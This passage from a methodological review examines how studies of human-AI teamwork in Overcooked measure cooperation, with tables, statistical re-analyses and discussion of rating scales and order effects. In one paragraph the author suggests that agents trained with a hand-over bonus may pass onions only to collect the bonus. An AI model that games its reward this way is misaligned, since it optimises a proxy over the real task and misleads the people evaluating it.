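| **Forced Coordination** | | | | |
| Team score | 56.9 | 44.1 | 60.6 | 35.3 |
| Constructive interdependencies | 11.37 | 8.69 | 12.05 | 7.06 |
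| Non-constructive interdependencies | 2.87 | 2.76 | 3.08 | 3.44 |
| Human's triggers not taken up | 38% | 40% | 41% | 37% |

The score's correlation with the number of constructive interdependencies was 0.81 on Forced Coordination but only 0.19 on Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable sign of cooperation where a kitchen requires it, but not where it is optional.

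The clearest support for their complaint comes from games in which each AI partner played with a copy of itself. On Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE's team averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and HSP's only 1.82. Their example of MEP, which scored 140 with a human proxy on the same layout with only 1.05 constructive interdependencies, is less reliable. MEP has the same counts in the self-play results on both Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination (29.5), although its scores differ on both layouts, so one set of counts is probably a copying error.

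Biswas and colleagues also paired the partners with a scripted cook on Counter Circuit. The scripted cook only put onions on the middle counter, and the AI partner had to put them in the pot and serve the soup. Over 50 runs, COLE averaged 36 points and left 89% of the onions unused, while MEP averaged 43 points and left 76% unused. HSP and FCP used none of the onions and scored nothing.

The researchers see this as a failure to recognise and adapt to a cooperative partner. The zeros suggest a more basic breakdown, because HSP and FCP could have fetched their own onions and served soup without help. HSP did well with people on this layout in Yu and colleagues' study. These versions may not have seen anything like a counter full of onions in training.

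### Four hand-overs for every soup

On Forced Coordination, the average count of constructive interdependencies gives almost no information beyond the average score. Each soup needs three onions and a dish, and all four have to cross the counter, so each soup involves four constructive interdependencies. At the usual 20 points per soup, that is one for every five points.

| Forced Coordination, with people | COLE | MEP | HSP | FCP |
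|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score divided by five | 11.37 | 8.82 | 12.11 | 7.07 |
| Reported constructive interdependencies | 11.37 | 8.69 | 12.05 | 7.06 |

The strong correlation on this layout is therefore mostly arithmetic. If anything, 0.81 is lower than expected, since the correlation would be exactly 1 if every round had four hand-overs per soup. Some of the other counts don't fit the rules of the kitchen. COLE scored 200 on Forced Coordination when paired with a copy of itself. That is ten soups, which should take 40 hand-overs, but the reported average is 30.43. Either the software missed some hand-overs or the score and the count come from different sets of rounds.

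Forced hand-overs also make comparisons of counts between layouts misleading. COLE's count was six times as high on Forced Coordination as on Counter Circuit, but players on Forced Coordination have to hand items over, so any partner that served as many soups there would have had a similar count.

Even within one kitchen, a raw count favours teams that serve more soup. On Counter Circuit, COLE's teams had the most constructive interdependencies per round, but only about 0.5 per soup. FCP's teams had about 0.9 per soup, the highest of the four. Other researchers use proportions for this or similar reasons. *Beyond Task Performance* (2026), which studies teams of foraging agents with different roles, divides the tasks completed through cooperation by all completed tasks. *Teams without teams* (2026) uses the share of all recorded actions that build on another person's contribution. An Overcooked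 version could report the share of served soups that contain at least one constructive hand-over. On Forced Coordination that share would always be 100%, which would show that the kitchen, not the partner, was responsible.

### When working apart is good play

A low count is harder to interpret than a high one. Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Certifying cooperation*, point out that it may mean that the team didn't need to cooperate or that it tried and failed. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they know whether the layout requires cooperation. Biswas and colleagues worked this out by hand, which is easy for two small kitchens, but Zhang and Kambhampati showed that the question is computationally intractable in general.

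Molinghen and colleagues have a partial solution for a grid game in which agents block laser beams so that others can pass. They use a logic solver to check whether every way of winning within a fixed number of steps involves one agent helping another. Their results also show that a score can be unreliable even when a task requires cooperation. On new layouts certified to require help, trained teams got everyone out in at most 0.4% of attempts, but up to 29% of individual agents still reached an exit and earned points for it. Overcooked avoids this problem because it gives no points for half-finished soup.

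Cooperation is optional on Counter Circuit, but it can still be worthwhile. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes a version of this kitchen where players can act independently but can "greatly improve their efficiency" by coordinating. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) states that a perfect score requires passing onions over the middle counter, so a skilled pair that never does this is wasting time.

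The participants in this study were mostly beginners, though. Passing onions saves time only if the other cook picks them up, and Biswas and colleagues note that the strategy can fail if the partner doesn't. A player who sees three onions untouched on the counter does better to carry the fourth to the pot. HSP matched COLE's 120 points in self-play with less than a fifth of the constructive interdependencies, so at that level of play working apart did not lower the score.

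The Asymmetric Advantages layout, which Biswas and colleagues did not include, would be a harder test for the method. In Carroll and colleagues' example of this layout, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to serve, so they do best to divide the work that way. The cooks can work together excellently there without passing anything across a counter.

The paper's best answer to the objection is the percentage of triggers the AI partners ignored. If people kept offering onions on Counter Circuit and the partners left 70% to 98% of them unused, the low counts reflect more than a sensible choice to work apart. But putting an onion on the counter isn't always an offer. A cook can carry only one object, so a player who is holding an onion when a soup finishes cooking has to put it down before fetching a dish.

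Forced Coordination gives a rough idea of how many triggers go unused for reasons other than a partner turning down help. Nearly everything the giving cook puts on the shared counter there is meant for the other cook, yet the partners still left around 40% of triggers unused, perhaps because the pots were full or the round ended. The much higher figures on Counter Circuit suggest that the partners often ignored onions they could have used, but the percentages overstate how often they turned down help.

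*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores help without guessing at intentions. Its cooks are language models that can each reach only some of the ingredients and tools, so they have to ask each other for help in words. The paper scores requests and responses separately. A request counts as correct if it brings the other cook closer to a reference sequence of actions that the researchers wrote by hand, and a response counts as correct if it brings the responding cook closer to such a sequence. This works because each task has only a few correct sequences, which isn't true of open-ended play with people.

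### Players who felt helped

After each round, the students rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On Counter Circuit, they agreed slightly that their partner had responded to their attempts to work with it (3.33 on average) and had tried to work with them (3.31). Both averages were significantly above the neutral value of 3. The 24 students whose ratings the researchers could compare across the two layouts rated their partners as more responsive on Forced Coordination than on Counter Circuit (p = 0.035).

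Biswas and colleagues take the Counter Circuit ratings as a warning against relying on players' opinions, because the students felt their partners were cooperating while the logs showed few cooperative strategies. They also acknowledge that some students preferred to work independently.

The students may instead have noticed help that the count leaves out. For example, a partner that steps aside in a narrow corridor helps the human reach the pot sooner without handing anything over. Biswas and colleagues measure only cases where one action supplies what another needs, and they leave other kinds of cooperation to future work. The disagreement between ratings and logs could therefore come from the measure as easily as from the players' judgement.

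The published ratings aren't enough to show which of these explanations is right. They combine all four partners, and the test treats 169 ratings as independent although they come from at most 36 people. One question in the extended version is whether rounds with more interdependence also felt more cooperative to players, but the reported tests only compare average ratings with the neutral value and between layouts. The researchers have a log and a questionnaire for each round, so they could correlate interdependence with the ratings directly.

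### Someone has to write the action model

The software can't identify the preconditions and effects of actions in a new game, so someone has to describe them. Biswas and colleagues say that only this description has to change for each game, because they have separated it from the part of the software that finds and classifies interdependencies. This saves programming, but the person who writes the description also decides what counts as help.

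Suppose the human puts the third onion in a pot and the AI partner scoops out the soup 20 steps later. Scooping requires the soup to be ready. If the action model lists a ready soup as an effect of adding the third onion, the two actions form an interdependence. If the model treats cooking as something the pot does on its own, neither player made the soup ready, so no interdependence is counted. The paper's Overcooked example is a hand-over across a counter, and the paper doesn't explain how the model handles pots. How it handles them could change the Counter Circuit results a good deal. FCP's self-play team scored 60 there, or three soups, with no interdependence of either kind. Perhaps a single cook made each soup from start to finish, or perhaps one filled the pot and the other served from it, and the model didn't count this.

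Biswas and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty in an imagined search-and-rescue task. A nurse hands a medical kit to a police officer to free up both hands, then takes it back and treats a victim with it. The exchange was useful, but it counts as a loop under the definitions. They solve this by recording in the kit's state that the nurse passed it on temporarily, so that it doesn't return in the same state. This works only because someone has already judged the exchange useful. Someone would have to make the same judgement about a cook who puts an onion down to let the other cook pass and then picks it up again.

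Another solution is to choose a task where players can't succeed separately. For *NestRL*, Biswas and a partly different team used a kitchen with three salads, each needing one ingredient from each cook's side. The 25 human participants and their AI partners had to settle on the same recipe without talking. Researchers can therefore tell from a pair's success that the two cooks agreed on a recipe, without needing an action model.

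### Links between players and one player's useful work

The valuable-action ratio in the Hierarchical Language Agent study and the contribution rate in Zhang and colleagues' tests of DPT-Agent both measure one player at a time. Biswas and colleagues argue that such measures show how much each player took part, but not whether the players relied on each other. Three hypothetical ways of making two soups in Counter Circuit illustrate the difference.

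| How the cooks share the work | Team score | Soups served by each cook | Hand-overs across the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes one soup alone | 40 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| One passes six onions and two dishes; the other cooks and serves | 40 | 0 and 2 | 8 |
| One fills both pots; the other fetches dishes and serves | 40 | 0 and 2 | 0 |

Every action in the table is useful, so a measure of each cook's useful actions would rate all three teams highly. Counting deliveries, as McDonald and Gonzalez did, separates the first team from the other two, and counting hand-overs identifies the second. The third team depends on cooperation as much as the second, since neither of its cooks finishes a soup alone, but it would get no credit for this unless the action model covered pots.

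Counting hand-overs can also reward pointless ones. If the AI partner puts an onion on the counter when it could have reached the pot in two steps, and the human then carries the onion to the pot, the hand-over counts as a constructive interdependence even though it wasted the human's time. A useful-action measure would be a good check because it could show that the human was doing most of the cooking.

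The paper's totals don't show who helped whom. When people played with FCP on Counter Circuit, they left it plenty of onions and dishes, but it used only 2% of them. The teams still averaged nearly two interdependencies per round, counting all kinds, so most of the help must have gone the other way, with people picking up things that FCP had put down. The software labels a giver and a receiver in every pair, so the researchers could report the two directions separately. Molinghen and colleagues keep this information by drawing a timed arrow from helper to beneficiary for each act of help.

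Biswas and colleagues also tried using the count to train partners. They added a bonus to the ordinary reward:

new reward = task reward + 0.3 × constructive interdependencies

With the bonus, programs trained by FCP, MEP and HSP formed more and more constructive interdependencies over five million steps, while their scores stayed about the same as without it. The researchers conclude that programs can learn to cooperate without losing points. But passing is supposed to save time, and the extra hand-overs didn't lead to more soup, so the programs may have learned to pass onions for the bonus whether or not passing helped. The published results are training curves, which don't show whether people would work better with these partners or like them more.

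## Scores, rating scales and final rankings in the Overcooked studies of 2026

The newest studies usually measure both how much people score with a partner and how well they like it, but differ in how long they let people play with each partner before asking for a judgement, and in how they ask for it.

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, published in October 2026, collected ratings and a final ranking. It introduced an AI partner called Predicting Intention of Partner (PIP) for kitchens in which each cook sees only the nearby squares. PIP estimates where the other cook is when they are out of view, and what they will probably do next. The study used Burrito, a game related to Overcooked, in which cooks grill meat or mushrooms, boil rice and wash plates.

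The study compared PIP with GAMMA and GOAT. All three train with simulated partners from a generative model that imitates a population of trained programs. GAMMA samples these partners at random. GOAT uses a second program to search for partners that do well with copies of themselves but badly with GOAT.

The 66 participants played one two-minute round with each of the three partners, in random order and without knowing which was which. Right after each round, they rated that partner on seven-point Likert items, which the researchers grouped into six categories. They ranked all three partners at the end.

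| | PIP | GOAT | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (standard error) | 476.0 (22.7) | 370.4 (18.4) | 355.7 (19.7) |
| First choices | 48 | 8 | 10 |
| Coordination | 5.01 | 3.26 | 3.68 |
| Predictability | 4.83 | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| Adaptability | 4.89 | 3.11 | 3.29 |
| Role complementarity | 4.35 | 2.80 | 3.09 |
| Subjective experience | 5.02 | 3.13 | 3.33 |
| Overall | 5.27 | 3.18 | 3.45 |

PIP's leads in score, ranking and all six categories remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Its average ratings are all above 4, the middle of the scale, while its rivals' are all below 4. Players therefore seem to have liked PIP, whereas the ranking shows only that they preferred it to the others.

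The agreement between score and opinion is less impressive because players could see their score during the round. It also isn't clear whether they ranked ease of cooperation, as in the main text, or the overall experience of collaborating, as in the appendix. Percentages are as unreliable here as they were for HLA's scores. PIP's overall rating is 66% higher than GOAT's, but it would be 96% higher if the same answers were numbered from 0 to 6.

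### Ten first choices against eight

GOAT had the second-highest score, but fewer players ranked it first than any other partner. Its score differed from GAMMA's by 15 points. A correct burrito with three ingredients earns at least 80 points, which the game splits between the two cooks, so the difference is less than half the points for one burrito even if the published scores count only one cook's share. The difference would be statistically significant only if players' scores with the two partners had a correlation above about 0.9, which is unlikely after one short round with each.

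The PIP study compares PIP with each rival but doesn't test GOAT against GAMMA. However, its published test results and first-choice counts fit only one complete set of rankings, if nobody gave two partners the same place:

| Place | PIP | GAMMA | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48 | 10 | 8 |
| Second | 10 | 33 | 23 |
| Third | 8 | 23 | 35 |

In these rankings, 37 people put GAMMA above GOAT and 29 did the reverse, a preference margin of 0.12. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in ten. The complete rankings are better evidence than the ten and eight first choices, which leave out how the other 48 people ordered the two partners, but neither establishes a preference.

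GAMMA also has a higher rating than GOAT in all six categories, by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The same people gave all six ratings, so the six differences aren't independent evidence. Players may slightly prefer GAMMA, but confirming this would take a larger study. Tests with simulated partners don't settle which agent scores higher. GOAT was well ahead on one of Burrito's four layouts and about level with GAMMA on the other three, while GAMMA was ahead in a version of Overcooked with a limited view. So GOAT and GAMMA are not an example of players preferring a lower-scoring partner.

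### Eight copies of each partner

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, published in November 2026, introduces a new partner called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). Each of the 73 participants played one 200-step round with CECP and one with each of five rivals, on either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Three of the rivals, FCP, MEP and CoMeDi, are population methods. The other two are PACE, which learns to identify its partner, and CEC, which learns by self-play in a large variety of kitchens.

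CECP scored significantly higher than all five. Players also rated it as better at adapting to them, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The written results leave out the other four statements players rated, which cover consistency, human-likeness, enjoyment and overall ability to coordinate.

The researchers found some behavioural support for the rating on adaptation. In games without human players, they paired CECP with programs from early, middle and late stages of training, and its moves in the same situation depended on the partner's stage. In one situation on Coordination Ring, CECP tended to put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was well trained. With a less trained partner, it tended to choose the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

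For each method, the researchers trained eight copies from different random starting points and drew one at random for each player. Copies of the same method can settle on different habits, as the Other-Play models did in Hanabi. From the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, facing up with an onion, some CEC copies set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. A study with only one copy would test one of these habits and attribute the result to CEC in general.

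Copies trained with the same method can also differ a great deal in skill. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) trained twelve copies of one method for a three-cook kitchen called Pipeline. The copies averaged 155.5 points, but the best reached 272. If researchers choose which copy people play with instead of drawing one at random, they can make a method look much better than it usually is.

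Recruiting more people doesn't solve the problem of having only one copy. Suppose the copies' true averages have a standard deviation of c points and rounds with the same copy have a standard deviation of r points. With k copies and n rounds, the standard error of a method's average is roughly

√(c²/k + r²/n)

If c is 10 and r is 25, then 73 rounds with one copy give a standard error of 10.4 points. Doubling the number of rounds lowers it only to 10.2, but spreading the original 73 rounds over eight copies lowers it to 4.6.

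The CECP study's significance tests treat all rounds as independent. Rounds with the same copy tend to be alike, so this makes the results look too certain. In the example above, such a test would use a standard error of 3.2 instead of 4.6. The tests for the scores also don't account for the same people having played with all six partners, which usually makes the results look less certain than they are. The published results don't show which error is larger.

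### Rating a human teammate

Most studies have no benchmark for players' ratings of an AI partner. An average trust rating of 3.5 out of 5 could be poor or excellent, depending on how people would rate another person in the same kitchen. In a study published in May 2026, Sheng and Paleja collected people's ratings of each other by putting two people and an AI partner in one team.

Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), a new AI partner, trains with programs that earned extra reward for actions that help a teammate do something useful next. IBTS earns a bonus when the team's play starts to resemble that of high-scoring teams.

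Ten of the 30 participants played alone with an AI partner, and the other 20 formed ten teams of two people and one AI partner. Everyone played with IBTS, MEP and GAMMA, in random order. They played three rounds with each partner, always on Forced Coordination, then Pipeline, then Asymmetric Advantages, and then filled in a questionnaire about that partner. The game advanced only when every player had chosen a move, so the AI partner couldn't move faster than the people.

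IBTS scored significantly higher in four of twelve comparisons. With one human, it averaged 251.4 on Pipeline, compared with 217.0 for MEP and 173.7 for GAMMA. With two humans, it averaged 479.1 on Forced Coordination, compared with 435.1 for MEP and 423.0 for GAMMA. Sheng and Paleja corrected for the two comparisons in each kitchen but not for all twelve. The p value for IBTS against GAMMA on Pipeline was 0.0039, the lowest the test can give with ten players and this correction, which means that all ten scored higher with IBTS. Only this result would remain significant after correcting for all twelve comparisons.

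In the three-player teams, six statements came in two versions, one about human teammates and one about AI teammates. People rated IBTS more favourably overall than MEP and GAMMA, but they trusted the AI partners less than they trusted their human teammates. A study that compared only the AI partners would have missed this difference, and readers might have assumed that the highest of the three ratings was a good one.

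The comparison isn't entirely fair to the AI partners. Players knew which teammate was human, and all but one of the two-person teams took part in person. Talking was forbidden, but teammates could exchange looks, and some people may not want to call the person next to them untrustworthy. Each player also had the same human teammate for all nine rounds but each AI partner for only three. Hiding who was human, as in the Hanabi games of 2022, would show how much of the gap comes from behaviour in the game.

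The study had no all-human teams, so it provides no human baseline for the scores. In a three-player team, the score is also a weaker measure of the AI partner, because two people can make up for its mistakes.

### Different people behind the scores and the ratings

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, published in November 2025, recruited more people than any of these studies, but its results don't include many of those participants. Its new AI partner, TALENTS, sorts partners' strategies into types and, during play, keeps updating its estimate of which type the human resembles.

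The 119 participants each played one four-minute round with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with a partner that had trained directly with a population of programs. They rated each partner after its round. The researchers removed the rounds of inactive players and, separately, the survey answers of people who failed questions designed to catch careless respondents.

They don't give the number of people left in each analysis, but the test results reveal it. They report F(2,166) = 5.76 for team score, F(2,122) = 4.31 for team fluency and F(2,122) = 3.23 for trust. With three partners and three groups of players, one for each layout, the second number in brackets should be

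2 × (number of people − 3)

The score analysis used data from 86 people and the ratings analysis used data from 64. At least 31 people must be in both, and possibly all 64.

Removing careless answers is sensible, but the scores and ratings may then describe somewhat different groups. For example, the 64 people with usable ratings might have scored much the same with all three partners, while the others produced most of the difference in scores. Reporting the scores of those 64 people separately would show whether this happened. Excluding inactive players is also risky, because some people may stop playing when a partner frustrates them. Removing their rounds would then make the worst partner look better than it was.

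TALENTS scored significantly higher than both comparison partners. The paper reports the same for its ratings, but its follow-up tests show a significant lead only over the population-trained partner, and only for fluency and trust. Neither result would remain significant after correction for the five questionnaires. The smaller sample may be part of the reason, since differences in ratings are harder to detect with 64 people than with 86.

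### One round or eight

*CooT* gave players eight rounds with each partner, more than any of the other four studies. Its new partner, the Coordination Transformer, uses a record of up to five previous rounds to adjust to its human teammate. The 36 participants played on Coordination Ring, rated each partner after its eight rounds and ranked the four partners by dragging them into order. In the table, BC is a partner that learned by imitating other programs.

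| | CooT | MEP | BC | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 63.5 | 53.0 | 51.0 | 40.5 |
| Collaboration rating | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Adaptivity rating | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| First choices | 18 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

BC scored 10.5 points more than HSP, but players rated HSP higher for both collaboration and adaptivity. The two tied on first choices, with five people choosing each. BC also scored almost as much as MEP, but players rated it far lower for collaboration. Scores and opinions disagree more here than they do for GOAT and GAMMA, though the published results include no test of this disagreement.

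The five studies made the following choices:

| New partner | People | Play with each partner before judging it | Judgement | Human teammate rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | 66 | One round of two minutes | Ratings and ranking | No |
| CECP | 73 | One round of 200 steps | Ratings | No |
| IBTS | 30 | Three rounds, each in a different kitchen | Ratings | Yes, in three-player teams |
| TALENTS | 119 | One round of four minutes | Ratings | No |
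| CooT | 36 | Eight rounds in the same kitchen | Ratings and ranking | No |

A single round is enough to show how a partner plays with a stranger, and leaves time for people to try more partners. But it can't fairly test a partner that learns from one round to the next. CooT starts with an empty record and adds each round only when it ends, so in a one-round study it would never use its main ability. The same problem may affect PACE in the CECP study. According to the TALENTS study, PACE adapts well between rounds but can't form a useful estimate of its partner within a single round. CECP's lead over PACE after 200 steps therefore doesn't show which partner people would do better with after an hour.

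TALENTS adapts within a round, so one long round suits it better than several short ones. If players had to compare partners after every two rounds, as in the FCP study, CooT and PACE would have little time to adjust.

More rounds also give people time to work around a partner's faults, as free play did in the Hidden-Utility Self-Play study. The average score over all eight rounds therefore reflects both the partner's learning and the player's. Comparing first-round and eighth-round scores for CooT and for a partner that doesn't learn between rounds would help separate them. Players could also rate each partner after the first and eighth rounds, which would show whether they come to like a partner more after a poor first impression.

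## How ratings and rankings can mislead

Only the player knows what it was like to play with a partner. But a player's answer also depends on how researchers word the question, how the round ended and what the player did beforehand. Researchers can then draw the wrong conclusion when they combine many answers into one result.

### One statement or fourteen

Researchers who use Overcooked often ask players to rate single statements. "The agent adapted to me when making decisions" appears word for word in both *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* and *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), which introduced GAMMA in a study of 80 players. Shared wording makes studies easier to compare, but it doesn't show how reliable the answers are. One player may agree because the partner stepped aside, and another because the round went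 well.

Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (*Four Years in Review*, 2020) examined 110 papers from a conference on human-robot interaction and found that only three used properly designed rating scales and analysed them correctly. They consider one statement enough for something simple, such as how much a person likes a product, but recommend at least four for something as complex as trust. Each answer contains some random error, much of which cancels out when researchers add up several related answers. By this standard, one question is enough to find out which partner a player prefers, but not to measure how much the player trusts it.

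In April 2026, Attig and colleagues published two questionnaires for rating a partner, which they had tested with 409 people in three studies. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale (PCS) has 15 statements, such as "I had the feeling that the agent was dependable." They cover eight features of a good partner, such as being predictable and making its intentions clear, which come from a theory of joint activity. The Teaming Perception Scale (TPS) has nine statements, three each on the team as a whole, the player's own contribution and the partner's. People answer on a six-point scale, and both questionnaires have a matching version for human partners.

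The 409 people were 94 students who played Hanabi, 182 people who checked facts with a chatbot, and 133 drivers who used Tesla's trip planner and answered only the PCS. The Hanabi players also rated how confident they were in each answer. Attig and colleagues dropped one PCS statement, about whether the partner realised that the two players had different approaches, because players were unsure how to answer it and their answers fitted poorly with those to the other statements.

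To measure reliability, they used Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the answers to a set of statements agree. If k statements have an average correlation of r with one another, alpha is roughly

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The PCS had an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, and values above 0.9 count as excellent. With 14 statements, this corresponds to an average correlation between statements of about 0.49. Four statements with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.79, and a single statement would have a reliability of only 0.49.

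| Hanabi players' ratings, from 1 to 6 | Human partner | Rule-based partner | Learned partner | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| TPS: the team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| TPS: the partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 0.69 to 0.80 |
| TPS: the player's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.37 to 0.50 |

Both questionnaires clearly separated the learned partner from the other two, but this was an easy test because the learned partner was poorly prepared for playing with people. The PCS difference between the human and rule-based partners was small (p = 0.021), and the difference in their total TPS ratings was not significant. Players found out whether their partner was human after the games but before they filled in the questionnaires, so the PCS difference may partly reflect that knowledge.

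Players rated their own contribution about the same with every partner. Attig and colleagues suggest that people tend to see themselves as cooperative whoever they play with, and that Hanabi leaves them little choice about cooperating. They advise researchers to interpret these three statements with particular caution.

A high alpha doesn't show that a questionnaire measures what its name suggests. If players form one general opinion of a partner and repeat it in all 14 answers, alpha will be high. In the Hanabi study, the PCS and the TPS ratings of the team correlated at 0.76 to 0.83. Allowing for measurement error raises these correlations to roughly 0.84 to 0.91, so for these players the two questionnaires measured nearly the same thing.

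All the statements in both questionnaires are also favourable, and some people tend to agree with any statement they read. Schrum and colleagues describe a study in which 60% of people agreed with a statement and 60% agreed with its opposite. This tendency matters less when the same people rate several partners, but it makes a rating of 4.1 out of 6 hard to interpret by itself.

Biswas and colleagues asked Overcooked players about the statement "My partner and I worked together to deliver the soups." The TPS has a very similar one: "The agent and I worked together towards a goal." The TPS version has the advantage that researchers know how it relates to other statements and how people answer it about a human partner. But answering all 23 statements in the two questionnaires takes about a minute per partner, based on the average of two to three seconds per answer that Schrum and colleagues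 give. That is as long as a whole round in the Fictitious Co-Play study.

### Winners like their partners more

In hand-and-brain chess, two partners share each move. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides which knight to move and where. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 chess players each played a full game with the same AI partner, set to the same strength, and chose a role on every turn. Their opponent was a program about as strong as they were.

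Thirteen players won, four lost and four drew. On a scale from 0 to 6, the winners rated team cohesion 2.82 on average, while the others rated it 1.94. Winners also gave higher ratings on the three other subjects.

| Subject of the rating | Winners' lead | p value |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.88 | 0.025 |
| Agreement with the partner's moves | 0.76 | 0.056 |
| Trust | 0.92 | 0.117 |
| Satisfaction | 0.97 | 0.220 |

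Only the difference in cohesion is statistically significant, and it wouldn't be after a standard correction for four tests. The study had 21 players, too few to show whether the result affects some ratings more than others. The lead is largest in satisfaction, but the evidence for it is weakest because those ratings varied most.

The winners may also have had good reasons to rate the partner higher. Its settings were the same in every game, but its moves varied. One player became wary of it after an early move that lost a knight. A blunder like that makes a win less likely and also justifies a lower rating.

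An experiment with Hanabi could separate the two explanations. Researchers could pair all the players with the same AI partner and give some of them easy decks and others hard ones, without telling them which they had. If the players with easy decks rated the partner higher, the decks would be the cause, because the partner would play the same way in both groups.

Researchers can also adjust the ratings for the score, as McDonald and Gonzalez did, but this can remove too much. If players rate a partner highly because it helps them serve an extra soup, the adjustment removes part of that approval. Publishing both the raw and adjusted ratings is safer. Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting their rankings before the scored rounds.

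### Practice, order and novelty

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, players' scores rose as they played more rounds, and about half of the players described themselves as new to Overcooked. The researchers randomised the order of the partners, so the improvement didn't consistently favour any of them.

Varying the order works well if practice helps equally with every partner, but one partner may teach people more than another. Suppose a new player would score 100 with either of two partners. Partner A passes onions across the counter, so people who start with A learn to do this and then score 120 with B. People who start with B learn less and then score 104 with A. If half the players start with each, B averages 110 and A averages 102, so B looks better because of what A taught the players. Comparing only the first partner each person met would avoid this mistake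 but use just half the data.

Researchers can check for order effects by comparing results from the first, second and later games people play. Zhu et al. (2026) did this in *Choose Your Agent* for 81 people who each played three negotiation games. Average gains, on a common scale, were 0.556 in the first game, 0.557 in the second and 0.611 in the third. Zhu et al. conclude that order had no significant effect and that their counterbalancing worked. But the rise from the second game to the third (p = 0.068) could be anything from zero to about 0.11, a fifth of the average gain.

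Comparing players' scores with an AI to their solo scores can also mislead if everyone plays alone first, because practice or fatigue may change the later scores. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered questions alone and then with an AI. A randomly chosen group worked alone twice before getting the AI, which let the researchers separate the AI's effect from those of practice and fatigue. The AI's estimated benefit was then somewhat larger than in the main analysis, so the fixed order had hidden part of it.

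In Overcooked, having people play alone before they play with AI partners is more likely to exaggerate the partners' benefit than to understate it. The 25 players in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* played two solo games on each layout before playing it with the AI partners. They knew the layout least during the solo games, so the partners may have added less than the comparison suggests. Another solo game at the end would help show how much of the improvement came from practice.

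Practice before the main comparison also helps. *NestRL* gave participants two blocks of five rounds with rule-based partners, then varied the order of the AI partners it compared.

People can prefer a version because it is called new, even if it works no differently from the old one. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The two versions in each pair differed only in appearance and a label, "old" or "new". Up to 77% of people preferred the version labelled "new". The label had less effect on performance, although people missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse.

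The 77% is the highest figure the researchers report, so it shouldn't be used as a general estimate. But with 48 people it equals a preference margin of 0.54, larger than many margins between AI partners that do differ. Researchers can avoid this bias by identifying partners only by hat colour, as Zhang and colleagues did, and by not announcing which one is new.

Neutral labels don't stop players from favouring a partner just because its behaviour is new to them. *From Perception to Action* (2026), a study of energy-saving features in a chatbot, let people explore the tool without time pressure before recording began, but acknowledges that novelty may still have affected the results. Free play in the Hidden-Utility Self-Play study also gave players time to get used to their partners, though half an hour with four partners may not be enough for the novelty to wear off.

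### Guessing what the researcher hopes for

Experimenter demand can also distort reported preferences. In *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) found from 450 interviews in Bangalore that people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. According to Ma and colleagues, this happened even when the two alternatives were identical.

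Studies in which people only learn the hypothesis have found weaker effects. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 52 studies in which researchers told participants what they expected to find. On average, answers moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, but the effect varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a large shift towards the hypothesis or a moderate one away from it.

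In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) tested 2,252 people recruited through Prolific. In one experiment, people divided a dollar with a stranger, and some were told that the researchers expected people to give more than usual. In that group, 57% believed the hypothesis was that people would give a large share, compared with 14% of those who received no hint. But the group given the hint gave 35 cents on average and the group without it gave 32 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other two experiments also found no significant effect.

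Many Overcooked players take part online and never meet the researchers, so their situation is closer to Woodley and colleagues' experiments than to the interviews in Bangalore. The risk of a demand effect is greater in studies such as Siu and colleagues' in 2021, where a researcher ran each session by video call. Even so, a small demand effect could explain a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, but it can't explain one as large as the gap of about 1.2 between Attig and colleagues' rule-based and learned partners.

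Players who can't tell which partner the researchers built can't favour it on purpose, but they may guess that it's the one that plays best and exaggerate a preference they already have. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, the researcher gave volunteers a true but broad description of the topic and asked them at the end what they thought the study was about. In *How Participants Respond to Computer Delays* (2024), 79 participants had guessed what the study was about. The researchers sorted these guesses into categories, repeated their analyses and got much the same results.

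### How many people make a margin?

A preference margin of 0.50 is a split of 45 to 15 among 60 people, but only 9 to 3 among 12.

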